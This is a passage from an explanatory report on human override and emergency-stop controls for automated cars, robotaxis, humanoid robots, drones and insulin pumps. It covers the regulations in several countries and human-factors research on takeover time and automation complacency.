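- Films or games that the car itself provides would have to stop when the handover starts. Regulation 157 already requires this for the car's own displays. Neither rule reaches the commuter's phone.

The same group would rewrite the test of readiness. Instead of touching the wheel, the person would have to be physically positioned to use the controls. They could look at several areas relevant to driving rather than only one, and they would have to respond appropriately to the transition. This is a better test, because the Autopilot crashes showed that a hand on the wheel is weak evidence of readiness, while a driver who steers correctly around the first cone has shown some readiness. But it also means that the driver and the computer will both be steering for a few seconds,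 and an investigator may struggle to tell which of them caused a swerve.

The transition to driver assistance may be the more dangerous of the two open subjects. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a December 2025 proposal by Germany and the United Kingdom to let an automated system fall back to assisted driving. This would be gentler than handing over everything at once, but the commuter would seem to see little change. The car would keep steering and braking, and only a signal on the display would show that the commuter was again responsible for watching the road and for any crash.

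None of this will be settled soon. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group's next session is due to open in The Hague on 7 December 2026, with user safety on the agenda. Under its mandate, the group has until January 2029 to produce the final drafts of amendments.

### China keeps the override

China has gone furthest in turning the shared text into binding law. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. The standard covers cars, buses and trucks with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, and applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028.

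The standard requires both an override that deactivates the system and checks that the driver is ready to take over. If a Level 3 fallback user does not take over, the vehicle must manoeuvre into a safe state and be able to change lanes while doing so. China's representative told the UN working group in January 2026 that the national rule built on the draft template but added more detailed provisions.

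A carmaker that sells the same model in several markets may therefore have to guarantee an override in China, while UN rules let it disable the manual controls during automated driving. The rules are compatible if the override requires a deliberate act, such as a firm pull on the wheel or pressing a dedicated button, and the car ignores accidental contact. They conflict only when a driver deliberately overrides the car at a bad moment, where the Chinese rule gives more weight to the driver's decision than the UN rules do.

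### The United States removes the pedals

American policy is moving towards vehicles that have no manual controls for overriding the automation. No federal standard explicitly requires a human driver, but several were written for vehicles that have one. The brake standard, for example, requires a foot control for the main brakes, so a car without a brake pedal cannot comply. The maker of such a car needs an exemption, and the ordinary exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles per maker per year.

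NHTSA has been loosening these limits. In August 2025, it gave Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, an exemption to demonstrate vehicles without steering wheels or pedals. The next month, it announced plans to amend the standards on gear selectors, windscreen wiping and defrosting, and lights to account for automated vehicles without manual controls. The reasoning is that a clear windscreen does not improve safety if no one on board is driving. The UN forum made a similar change in June 2026, when it amended about 90 existing regulations so that they also fit vehicles without driver controls, UN News reported.

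The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would go further by raising the exemption cap to 90,000 vehicles per maker per year, requiring makers to prepare a safety case, and restricting what states may regulate. A House subcommittee approved it in February 2026, but the full committee, both chambers and the President still had to act.

The removal of the controls has so far moved faster than federal requirements for what replaces them. Inside Global Tech noted in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force. Since then, NHTSA's main project has been an update of its voluntary guidance, which it opened on 31 July 2026. The agency's presentation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists possible chapters on remote assistance, the interface between people and the system, and driverless deployment. Comments close in July 2027 at the earliest.

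### The United Kingdom divides up the driver's duties

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is organised around who is responsible for each thing a driver used to do. It treats a vehicle as travelling autonomously only if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A car that needs a watchful driver therefore does not qualify, even if it steers itself well. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to drive safely and legally by itself. The government must also set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers.

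| Role | Who it is | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| User-in-charge | The person in the vehicle who is in a position to drive but is not driving | Being fit to drive, insurance, the vehicle's condition, and the driving once the time to take over has run out |
| Authorised self-driving entity | The company that takes responsibility for the authorised vehicle, often its maker | How the vehicle drives itself, and honest safety information for the regulator |
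| Licensed operator | The company that oversees journeys with no user-in-charge | Detecting problems during a journey and responding to them |

If the commuter's car runs a red light while it is driving itself, the commuter commits no offence. The regulator can instead fine the authorised company, order it to put things right, or suspend the authorisation. If the car asks the commuter to take over and the commuter keeps reading, the commuter loses this protection when the time allowed for the transition runs out, but the system must still deal safely with the lack of a response. A drunk commuter breaks the law even while the car is driving itself, because a user-in-charge has to be able to take over.

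Of the national schemes, this one best matches the principle that responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability. Its weak point is the length of the transition. The commuter becomes answerable again when the transition ends, whether or not that person could have put down the laptop and understood the road in time. The scheme's fairness therefore depends on how the government sets and checks that period.

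People outside a car, such as a police officer who sees the driver looking at a screen, cannot tell whether the car is driving itself. Japan has proposed a special lamp for vehicles in automated mode, and surveys in Japan, the UK, the US and Germany found that about 70 per cent of respondents favoured some visible distinction, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Most of the British scheme does not operate yet, and the government has been aiming for the second half of 2027. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, explained in July that the Act still needed secondary legislation on authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring, and that the UN texts would probably inform the technical requirements.

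### The person at the other end of the connection

A robotaxi has no fallback user, but its company employs people who help it remotely. Companies and regulators use many names for this work. A British paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, groups these names into four kinds.

| Kind of support | What the remote person does | Who is driving |
|---|---|---|
| Remote termination | Disables the automated feature until someone lifts the order | The system, until the vehicle reaches a safe state |
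| Fleet management | Observes the vehicles | The system |
| Remote assistance | Gives the system information | The system |
| Remote driving | Steers, brakes and accelerates | The remote person |

The first versions of the UN texts do not cover remote assistance, which is first on the drafting group's list of missing subjects. EU law has covered it since *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs type approval of fully automated vehicles and provides for a "remote intervention operator". As adopted, the regulation bars this operator from driving but lets them switch the system on or off, ask it to stop safely, change the route, or confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is standing still. After an emergency stop, the operator may also ask the vehicle to move to a better place at up to 6 km/h.

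Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, describes a similar division of work. When a car can't interpret something, such as an odd arrangement of traffic cones, a remote worker answers a query from its software or suggests a path. The software treats the response as one input among several and may reject it. The worker can't steer or brake the car.

A person in the loop can also make a mistake that causes harm. In San Francisco in January 2024, a remote worker for Waymo overlooked a red light and told a waiting car to go. As the car entered the junction, an approaching moped rider braked and fell.

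Few companies disclose how many vehicles each worker handles. Cruise, a General Motors company that has since left the robotaxi business, reported one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 vehicles in 2023. In February 2026, Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. These ratios don't directly measure safety, because a fleet that seldom needs help can manage with fewer people. The difference between Cruise and Waymo may reflect better software as much as thinner staffing.

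Assistants advise the car instead of driving it mainly because of delay. Waymo put the typical one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. At 50 km/h, a car travels about three and a half metres in the 250 milliseconds before a worker overseas sees a pedestrian step out. It would travel much further while the worker reacted and the command was sent back. The delay makes no difference when an assistant is advising a stationary car about traffic cones.

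A lost connection also matters less when the system is driving. If the link fails during remote driving, the vehicle has no driver and must stop by itself. If it fails during remote assistance, the car can keep driving but cannot get an answer, so it may sit at the cones until the link returns. The British paper suggests that future UN rules might cover how a vehicle should perform when expected remote support does not arrive. Earlier events in San Francisco had shown why such a rule could be useful.

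### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco at its height. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on, some of them side by side, and other drivers had to drive around them. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

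Three days after the power cut, Waymo published an explanation of what went wrong. Its cars are designed to treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But as a precaution dating from the early days of the service, the software sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The power cut caused a surge in these requests, a backlog built up, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

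In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, 70 assistants take 30 seconds over each request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If each car asks for help once every ten minutes, the fleet sends 100 requests a minute and almost every car gets a prompt answer. If a power cut doubles the rate, so that each moving car asks once every five minutes, the fleet initially sends 200 requests a minute and cars stop faster than the assistants can release them. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue levels off when about 300 cars, nearly a third of the fleet, are blocking the road, each for around two minutes.

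The average number of cars per remote assistant is therefore a poor guide to whether help will be available when it is most needed. Independent problems, such as a double-parked van or a burst pipe, are spread over the day, but a power cut, an earthquake or a faulty software update affects every car at once. An operator would have to plan for that surge in demand, either by keeping many more people on call or by making sure the cars can manage without them.

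Waymo chose mainly the second course. It announced a software update that would tell its cars about a power cut in the area so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised better emergency plans and more work with the city and its emergency services. The update is probably right for dark traffic lights, since the cars crossed many of them without trouble, but it means that Waymo responded to a failure of human oversight by relying on it less.

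California had meanwhile passed a law that, since 1 July 2026, has let the emergency services send a robotaxi company an electronic boundary around an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave or avoid that area. It must also keep an emergency telephone line open and fit its vehicles with a device that lets a responder at the scene talk to a remote worker. These duties would have helped fire crews in San Francisco keep cars away from a street, but would not by themselves have moved a car that was already stuck waiting in the queue for an answer.

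### Should anyone keep an override?

The case for removing passengers' controls is strong in a robotaxi. The passenger may be a child, may be drunk, or may never have learned to drive, and many blind people value the service because it needs no driver. A passenger who grabs the wheel in alarm may turn a harmless manoeuvre into a crash. The safety record also favours automated driving. A 2025 study compared 56.7 million driverless Waymo miles with estimates for human drivers on similar roads, and found 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The researchers work for Waymo and such crashes are rare, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

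That record supports taking the driver out of the driver's seat, but it does not justify removing everyone. Waymo drove those miles with remote assistants available and with staff who could go to a stranded car and use its steering wheel to drive it away, so the figures cannot show how the same fleet would perform without them.

An override is most useful for faults that the system does not detect. A car that detects it is lost can request help or stop. But if it misclassifies a flooded underpass as a wet road, it will keep driving, and the passenger may be the only one who can see the water. A steering wheel would be little help to a passenger who cannot drive, but a button that signals the car to pull over requires no licence and little skill, and the car still controls the manoeuvre. The Chinese rule makes most sense for vehicles with a licensed person in the driving seat, because that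 person has some ability to use the authority it gives them.

Moving a stopped vehicle is a separate need, and the passenger is rarely the right person to do it. A fire crew blocked by an empty robotaxi can wait for a remote worker, push the car, or have a trained person get in and drive it away. A trained person can drive a Waymo car because it still has ordinary controls, and the company had trained more than 25,000 emergency responders to deal with its vehicles by the time of the power cut. Nobody can get in and drive a robotaxi built without a wheel or pedals. Regulators who exempt such vehicles from the rules on manual controls could reasonably ask the maker to show how someone on the street can move one when the remote staff are busy or the network is down.

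## What if stopping the product is itself dangerous?

A robotaxi that stops in the wrong place blocks the road, but some products can injure people just by stopping. A two-legged robot may fall over when its motors lose power, and a drone may drop out of the sky. A person who depends on an insulin pump can become seriously ill within hours if the pump stops.

The stop button is one of the oldest safeguards on powered machinery. It works well on a lathe or a conveyor belt because the danger comes from movement and the machine needs no power to stay where it is. The person pressing the button also doesn't have to understand the fault.

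ISO 13850, the International Organization for Standardization's design standard for emergency stops, requires them to be simple to use (ISO, 2015). A single human action must trigger the stop, which must be available at all times and override the machine's other functions. The stop must not create additional hazards, and a person should not have to consider its effects before pressing the button.

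That last requirement means engineers must work out in advance what a stop would do, whatever the machine is doing when someone presses the button. This is easy for a conveyor belt but much harder for a robot carrying a crate down stairs. The standard exempts machines if an emergency stop would not reduce their risk, but a humanoid's maker could hardly rely on that, because a stop could keep the robot's arms from crushing someone.

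The stop must also last until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset must not start the machine. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes an accident in which a stop ended by itself. A worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled the robot to resume its programmed path, and the robot struck the worker.

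### Three ways to stop

Engineers sort stops into three categories by what happens to the power. Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* gives the definitions from NFPA 79, an American standard for industrial machinery. The international standard IEC 60204-1 uses the same categories. The last column applies them to a walking humanoid.

| Category | What the machine does | Allowed as an emergency stop? | Likely result for a walking humanoid |
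|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to its motors at once | Yes | It collapses or topples |
| 1 | Comes to a controlled stop, then cuts the power | Yes | It can sit or kneel first, if it has time |
| 2 | Comes to a controlled stop and keeps the power on | No | It stands still and keeps balancing |

The sensor maker wenglor's *Stop Category* confirms that only categories 0 and 1 are suitable for stopping in danger. The restriction makes sense for ordinary machines, because a fault could set a powered machine moving again. But it rules out standing still, which is what people expect of each other when someone shouts "stop". A humanoid's emergency stop has to end in a position the robot can hold without power. Locking the joints with brakes would not be enough, because a rigid robot caught mid-step would still topple.

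### What a falling robot can do

The energy released in a fall is the robot's mass times gravity times the height its centre of mass drops. For a 70 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor:

70 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.9 m ≈ 620 joules

The same robot would have that much energy if it were moving at about 15 km/h. This energy is an upper limit, because the centre of mass of a robot lying on the floor is still some way above it. If the centre of mass ends up 10 cm above the floor, the fall releases about 550 joules, and a person underneath would absorb only part of that. But the head may hit harder than a speed of 15 km/h suggests. If a robot 1.63 m tall pivots stiffly about its feet like a falling pole, its head reaches the floor at roughly 25 km/h.

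Those dimensions are realistic. The average humanoid is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, according to Prather and Keller (2025) in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report by a study group of the engineers' association IEEE. Almost all have hard shells of metal, carbon fibre or plastic. Prather and Keller warn that a failing robot could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person underneath it. As Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out, the fall may be more dangerous than whatever made someone press the stop button.

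Agility Robotics, an American company whose Digit robots work in warehouses and factories, ran into this problem early. The third generation of Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because the robot would fall if it lost communication with the controller.

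Agility Robotics later moved Digit's safety controller onto the robot and gave it a category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over. The company still did not consider this enough to protect people nearby, and kept its deployed robots behind physical barriers.

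The fifth generation, unveiled in September 2026, is supposed to work without barriers, at a safe distance from people. In *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, Tangermann (2026) reports that Digit 5 detects people and then moves out of the way, stands still or sits down. Pras Velagapudi, the company's technology chief, says the response depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected". Sitting leaves the robot with the least distance to fall, but it takes time and could hurt someone standing close behind. The robot therefore has to choose between ways of stopping, and a safe choice depends on how accurately it detects the people around it.

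### Standards for robots that balance

No published ISO safety standard yet covers industrial robots that have to keep balancing. According to the proposal for one, listed by the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes such robots, while the standard for industrial robots does not address the risks of a robot moving around.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. It covers legged or wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would mean publication around mid-2028, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), an account from a company in the working group. In June 2026 ISO listed the text as a committee draft under consultation, and the German institute DIN records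 that a project to adopt it as a European standard began in January.

The draft applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and a second part will cover fitting the robots into particular workplaces. It leaves out household robots. A humanoid that helps an older person out of bed would instead come under ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots. Prather and Keller note that under this standard makers should minimise falling and overturning, but the stability tests it cites were designed for wheelchairs. The people least able to avoid a falling robot may therefore wait longest for a suitable standard.

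The IEEE group argues that makers of balancing robots cannot eliminate the hazard of a fall, only reduce the risk. It also questions the usual practice of rating safety functions by the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. That measure works for a relay that wears out, but a robot can slip on a wet floor even when every component is working. The group therefore wants makers to show how often a robot succeeds at particular tasks and under particular disturbances, such as walking on a slope or being pushed while carrying a load.

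One of the group's proposed tests deliberately destabilises the robot and measures the force of the fall, the final pose and how often the robot recovers. Another approach is to keep people out of the area where the robot might land. In the group's example, this area is a circle with a radius equal to the robot's height, adjusted for its direction and speed. When a person comes near, the robot plants both feet and takes a pose from which it would fall away from them if it lost power. That could work with one person in an open space, but there may be no safe direction to fall when people are on both sides.

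The group concedes that good test results do not prove a robot will perform well at work, because nobody can test every combination of task, floor and disturbance. It recommends letting companies gain experience with humanoids around people before dedicated standards exist. That is reasonable when the robots are behind barriers, but harder to justify in a home. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that key safety standards lag behind the technology.

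### A drone that loses its link

A 5 kg drone at a height of 100 metres holds about 4,900 joules of potential energy, eight times as much as the falling humanoid robot. If its radio link to the pilot fails, it cannot safely switch off, and it can hover only until its battery runs out.

The question matters most when the pilot can't see the drone. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) Part 107 rules require pilots of small drones to keep them in sight unless the agency grants a waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would allow routine flights beyond the pilot's sight without individual waivers.

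The FAA has also written lost-link requirements into the criteria it uses to certify particular models, including Matternet's M2 delivery drone, which it certified in 2022. When the link fails, the drone must automatically and immediately carry out a predetermined action, which the maker must choose and describe in the flight manual. The manual must also define when the link is too weak for the pilot to be sure of controlling the drone, and either the design or an operating limit must prevent take-off in that condition.

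In the EU, an operator flying a drone beyond sight generally needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment, or must declare that the flight follows a standard scenario. The standard scenario for such flights, available since January 2024, requires a class C6 drone and a controlled area of sparsely populated ground. EU product rules in force for several classes of drone also require a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link. If that fails, the drone must end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on people in the air and on the ground.

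The American criteria emphasise an action fixed beforehand, and the European rules emphasise its consequences, but a maker has to consider both. Suppose a drone's fixed action is to fly home. It is 6 km away, with an airspeed of 15 metres per second and ten minutes of battery left. In still air it would get home in under seven minutes. Against a headwind of 7 metres per second it would need twelve and a half, so the battery would run out on the way. A better plan would have the drone compare the distance, wind and battery and, if it can't get home, land at a site the operator has already checked.

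Each added condition makes the drone harder to predict. Helicopter pilots and air traffic controllers need to know where a drone will go when it has no link, and a drone that flies straight home is easier to plan around than one whose route depends on an onboard calculation. Operators can recover some of that predictability by limiting the drone to a few published routes and landing sites.

### An insulin pump that has to keep working

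An automated insulin pump can be dangerous whether it stops or keeps running. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, and the pump supplies a fast-acting kind in small doses around the clock. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar. If the supply stops, acids can build up in the blood within hours, a potentially fatal condition called ketoacidosis.

An automated insulin system has a glucose sensor, a pump and software that adjusts the dose. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created separate regulatory categories for the software and for pumps it can control. Makers must show that treatment remains safe when the connected devices lose contact and when they reconnect. One example in the pump regulation is returning to a safe, preprogrammed delivery rate. Makers must also test how the system handles events during the interruption, such as a blocked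 tube.

When the automation stops, the pump keeps delivering insulin, and the patient takes over the decisions the software was making, such as how much insulin to give for high blood sugar. An emergency stop that shut everything down would also stop the insulin. For the software, the FDA requires a study of how people use the system, to show that its intended users can use it safely.

The FDA does not prescribe one safe insulin rate for everyone, and even a rate that suits a patient on most days can be wrong at a particular moment. Suppose a patient has programmed one unit of insulin an hour, and the software has paused delivery because the patient's blood sugar is falling. If the sensor then fails, returning to the programmed rate would restart the insulin just when the patient needs less. When sensor readings were missing, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, an early automated system, delivered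 insulin at a cautious rate for up to 90 minutes before returning to manual operation. This gave the sensor time to recover, or the patient time to notice the problem.

A pump that stops without a safe fallback can harm its user. In 2024, Tandem recalled a phone app for its t:slim X2 pump because the app repeatedly crashed and restarted, which drained the pump's battery and could shut the pump down early. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class and reported 224 injuries but no deaths.

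### From "able to stop" to "able to reach a safe state"

If stopping a product is dangerous, the rule should require it to be able to reach a safe state that depends on the situation, rather than simply to stop. That means sitting down for a humanoid, landing at a clear site for a drone, and continuing to deliver insulin for a pump. The rules for driverless cars already take this approach.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that companies using autonomous robots in industry should define approved exit states before anyone withdraws a robot's permission to act. People then decide which endings are acceptable and when to stop, but the product still partly determines how the task ends, because the right ending depends on the situation. The robot has to detect the stairs or the person behind it, and the drone has to estimate whether it can get home.

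Letting the product decide how to stop is risky, since a person may be pressing stop because its software has made a bad decision. A humanoid that mistakes a child for a box may also sit down in the wrong place. Engineers can limit the problem with a simpler backup that doesn't depend on the main software. Digit's separate safety controller can step in when the main control system makes a bad decision. The EU requires class C6 drones to have a way of ending the flight that works independently of the autopilot, forces the drone down and prevents it from flying horizontally under power. A forced descent may destroy the drone and could hurt someone below, but that can be better than letting it fly on towards an airport.

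Someone must also decide how long the product may attempt a controlled stop before a cruder one, such as cutting the power, takes over. A humanoid that has three seconds to sit before its power goes off will usually avoid a fall, but three seconds is far too long for a person whose hand is caught in its grip. The robot could release its grip at once and keep its legs powered, but its parts can't always stop separately because, as Prather and Keller point out, humanoids also use their arms to balance.

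Legal wording written for stable machines can make it harder to stop a product safely. The European Union requires remote-controlled machinery to stop operating "automatically and immediately" when it loses its validation signal. A maker could reasonably argue that a balancing robot complies if it immediately begins to sit down, but an inspector who reads "immediately" as an instant power cut would be requiring the robot to fall. The Machinery Regulation's rule for supervisors of autonomous machines is more helpful because it also allows for a safe position.

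### Who may press stop?

In a factory, nearly anyone may press the emergency stop. The industrial switch maker IDEC says in its guidance that the operator and anyone else who might need the stop must be able to reach it directly. It recommends mounting hand-operated devices between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor. According to the sensor company Leuze, the device must be red on a yellow background so that people recognise it without thinking.

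A button on a humanoid's chest would meet the height recommendation, but anyone pressing it would be well inside the area where the robot could fall. Trained staff can carry a remote control, as Agility Robotics' customers do, but a passer-by on the pavement has only the button. This is another reason why pressing it should make the robot sit down rather than cut its power.

Bystanders have a strong claim to some way to stop a machine that moves among them. They never agreed to use it, and they may be the first to see that it has trapped someone. But if anyone can stop the machine, so can pranksters, thieves and protesters. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco protested against the expansion of a robotaxi service by putting traffic cones on the cars' bonnets, which immobilised them without the need for a stop button.

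People can also trigger a stop from a distance. Jamming a drone's radio link can set off its lost-link response, so that response must be safe even when someone triggers it on purpose. In 2019 the FDA warned that someone nearby could connect wirelessly to certain older Medtronic insulin pumps and deliver too much insulin or stop the supply. Because stopping a pump can endanger the patient, only the patient and authorised carers should be able to do it remotely.

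For robots in public places, it is probably most sensible to let anyone trigger a gentle stop and to reserve the power cut for trained people. The gentle stop would end the task and bring the robot to a safe state, and a remote worker would check the scene before restarting it. A prank would then delay the robot by a few minutes. This arrangement is harder to apply to a delivery robot on a tram crossing. It is normally safest for the robot to clear the tracks before stopping, but if someone's foot is under a wheel, it must stop where it is.

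## Can people use the control they are given?

A stop button or a steering wheel helps only if someone can use it in time. That person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what is happening, decide what to do, and act. The product then has to respond. Control fails if any of these steps fails, or if together they take too long to prevent harm.

Most of the measurements come from cars. A farmer supervising a driverless tractor from a tablet has to go through the same steps.

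### Ninety metres before the driver does anything

At 120 km/h, a car covers 33.3 metres every second. If the driver takes 2.7 seconds to respond to a takeover request, the distance covered before any steering or braking is:

33.3 m/s × 2.7 s ≈ 90 metres

At 120 km/h, a driver who needs ten seconds to respond travels 333 metres before starting to brake. Hard braking, at 8 m/s², then stops the car in about another 70 metres.

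*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, most of them published between 2015 and 2018. The studies had 4,556 participants and produced 520 average takeover times, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Takeover time was measured from the takeover request, or from the hazard if there was no request, until the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button. Nearly all the studies used driving simulators, and only five put people in a real car.

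The average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds because the situations were very different. In one experiment, people only had to brake when a bright red stop sign appeared, which took them 0.87 seconds. In the experiment with the slowest average, people had a 60-second countdown.

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study. The table gives the average differences, and the distance each represents at 120 km/h.

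| Condition | Effect on average takeover time | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s slower | 44 m |
| Eyes closed beforehand (five or fewer studies) | 1.19 s slower | 40 m |
| Other traffic nearby (five or fewer studies) | 0.49 s slower | 16 m |
| Looking at a task without holding anything | 0.29 s slower | 10 m |
| Takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s faster | 19 m |
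| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster | 33 m |
| Alert by sound or vibration instead of by sight alone (five or fewer studies) | 1.41 s faster | 47 m |

Holding a phone affects a driver's ability to take back control far more than watching a film on the dashboard does, perhaps because the driver has to put the phone down before taking the wheel.

Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time before the automation reaches its limit. A larger time budget added 1.35 seconds to the average takeover time, but an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found that it also led to better takeovers. A regulator who rewarded fast takeovers could therefore end up favouring cars that alert their drivers at the last moment.

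### The drivers behind the average

An average takeover time doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they are the ones most likely to crash. Suppose that takeover times in a car average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. Half the drivers would respond within 2.4 seconds, but one in twenty would need more than 5.5 seconds. One in a hundred would need nearly 8 seconds, during which the car would travel about 260 metres. If a fleet issued 10,000 takeover requests a day, about 100 responses a day would be that slow.

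The spread in this example is invented, but real takeover times are also skewed. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites 2017 work by Eriksson and Stanton, in which drivers who faced no emergency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. Eriksson and Stanton argued that researchers should report the full distribution instead of a single number. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with slower averages also had much more variation between drivers, so a design that slows the typical driver a little may slow some drivers a lot. Martens and Zhang, two of the same researchers, wrote more bluntly in their 2020 slides, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that "Collisions are outliers in the TOT distribution", where TOT stands for takeover time.

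It is also unclear how well simulator results apply to real roads. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, still uses the 2.72-second average but notes that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. The 2019 analysis found no significant effect of simulator quality, but it included only five real-car studies, too few to settle the question.

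Takeover time also leaves out what happens after the driver first responds. A driver who jerks the wheel after one second and swerves into the next lane would score well on this measure. To judge how well a driver takes over, researchers also have to measure how hard the driver brakes, how sharply the car moves sideways and how close it comes to the obstacle.

### Looking straight at the danger

Some drivers see a danger ahead and do nothing. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues reported three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The cars steered and braked very reliably, but the drivers had to supervise them. After about half an hour, the vehicle in front changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag.

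Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it, even though reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. The researchers had also explained the system's limits and told some drivers plainly that they were responsible for supervising it.

These drivers noticed the object but failed at the second step. Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers had not understood that they needed to act, because they expected the car to deal with the object. They had learned to expect this from half an hour of flawless driving by the car, despite what the researchers had told them.

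The experiment reveals a serious problem for attention monitoring, because a camera and a touch-sensitive wheel would have rated these drivers as attentive until impact. However, it tested a single surprise on a test track, so the 28 per cent figure does not estimate how often drivers fail to react on the road.

### Watching something that almost never fails

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore has to handle the hardest moments, with less recent practice than someone who does the job all day. The rest of the time, the operator has to watch a machine that the company installed because it does the job better than a person.

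People are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour. Bainbridge drew on this research to argue that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching something where very little happens for much longer than half an hour.

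People with other work to do are more likely to miss an automated system's failures when its reliability is constant. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers did several flight-simulation tasks at once while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They caught about four-fifths of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only about a third when it was constant. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures. The result suggests that a supervisor with one screen and no other duties may do well for a while, but a farmer who checks a tablet while doing the accounts probably will not.

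Psychologists call the loss of attention in people who monitor automated systems "automation complacency". A related problem, automation bias, also affects people's decisions. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, distinguishes between missing an event because the computer gave no prompt and following a prompt that is wrong. Students flew a simulated aircraft with gauges that they knew to be accurate, and some also had a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. When the computer failed to give a prompt, the students who had it missed 41 per cent of events, compared with 3 per cent for students without one. When it gave a wrong prompt, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

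Experts make the same mistake as students in a laboratory, who have little at stake. In a 2023 study of mammograms by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists saw assessments that they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82 per cent of the images when the suggestion was right and for 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent, so experience reduced the errors considerably but did not prevent them.

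### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driven by an automated system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed.

The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not assign legal fault. The board's investigators matched the car's data to video of the driver.

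| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
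| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Steers left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h). Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system detected Herzberg in plenty of time but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks, although Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for them.

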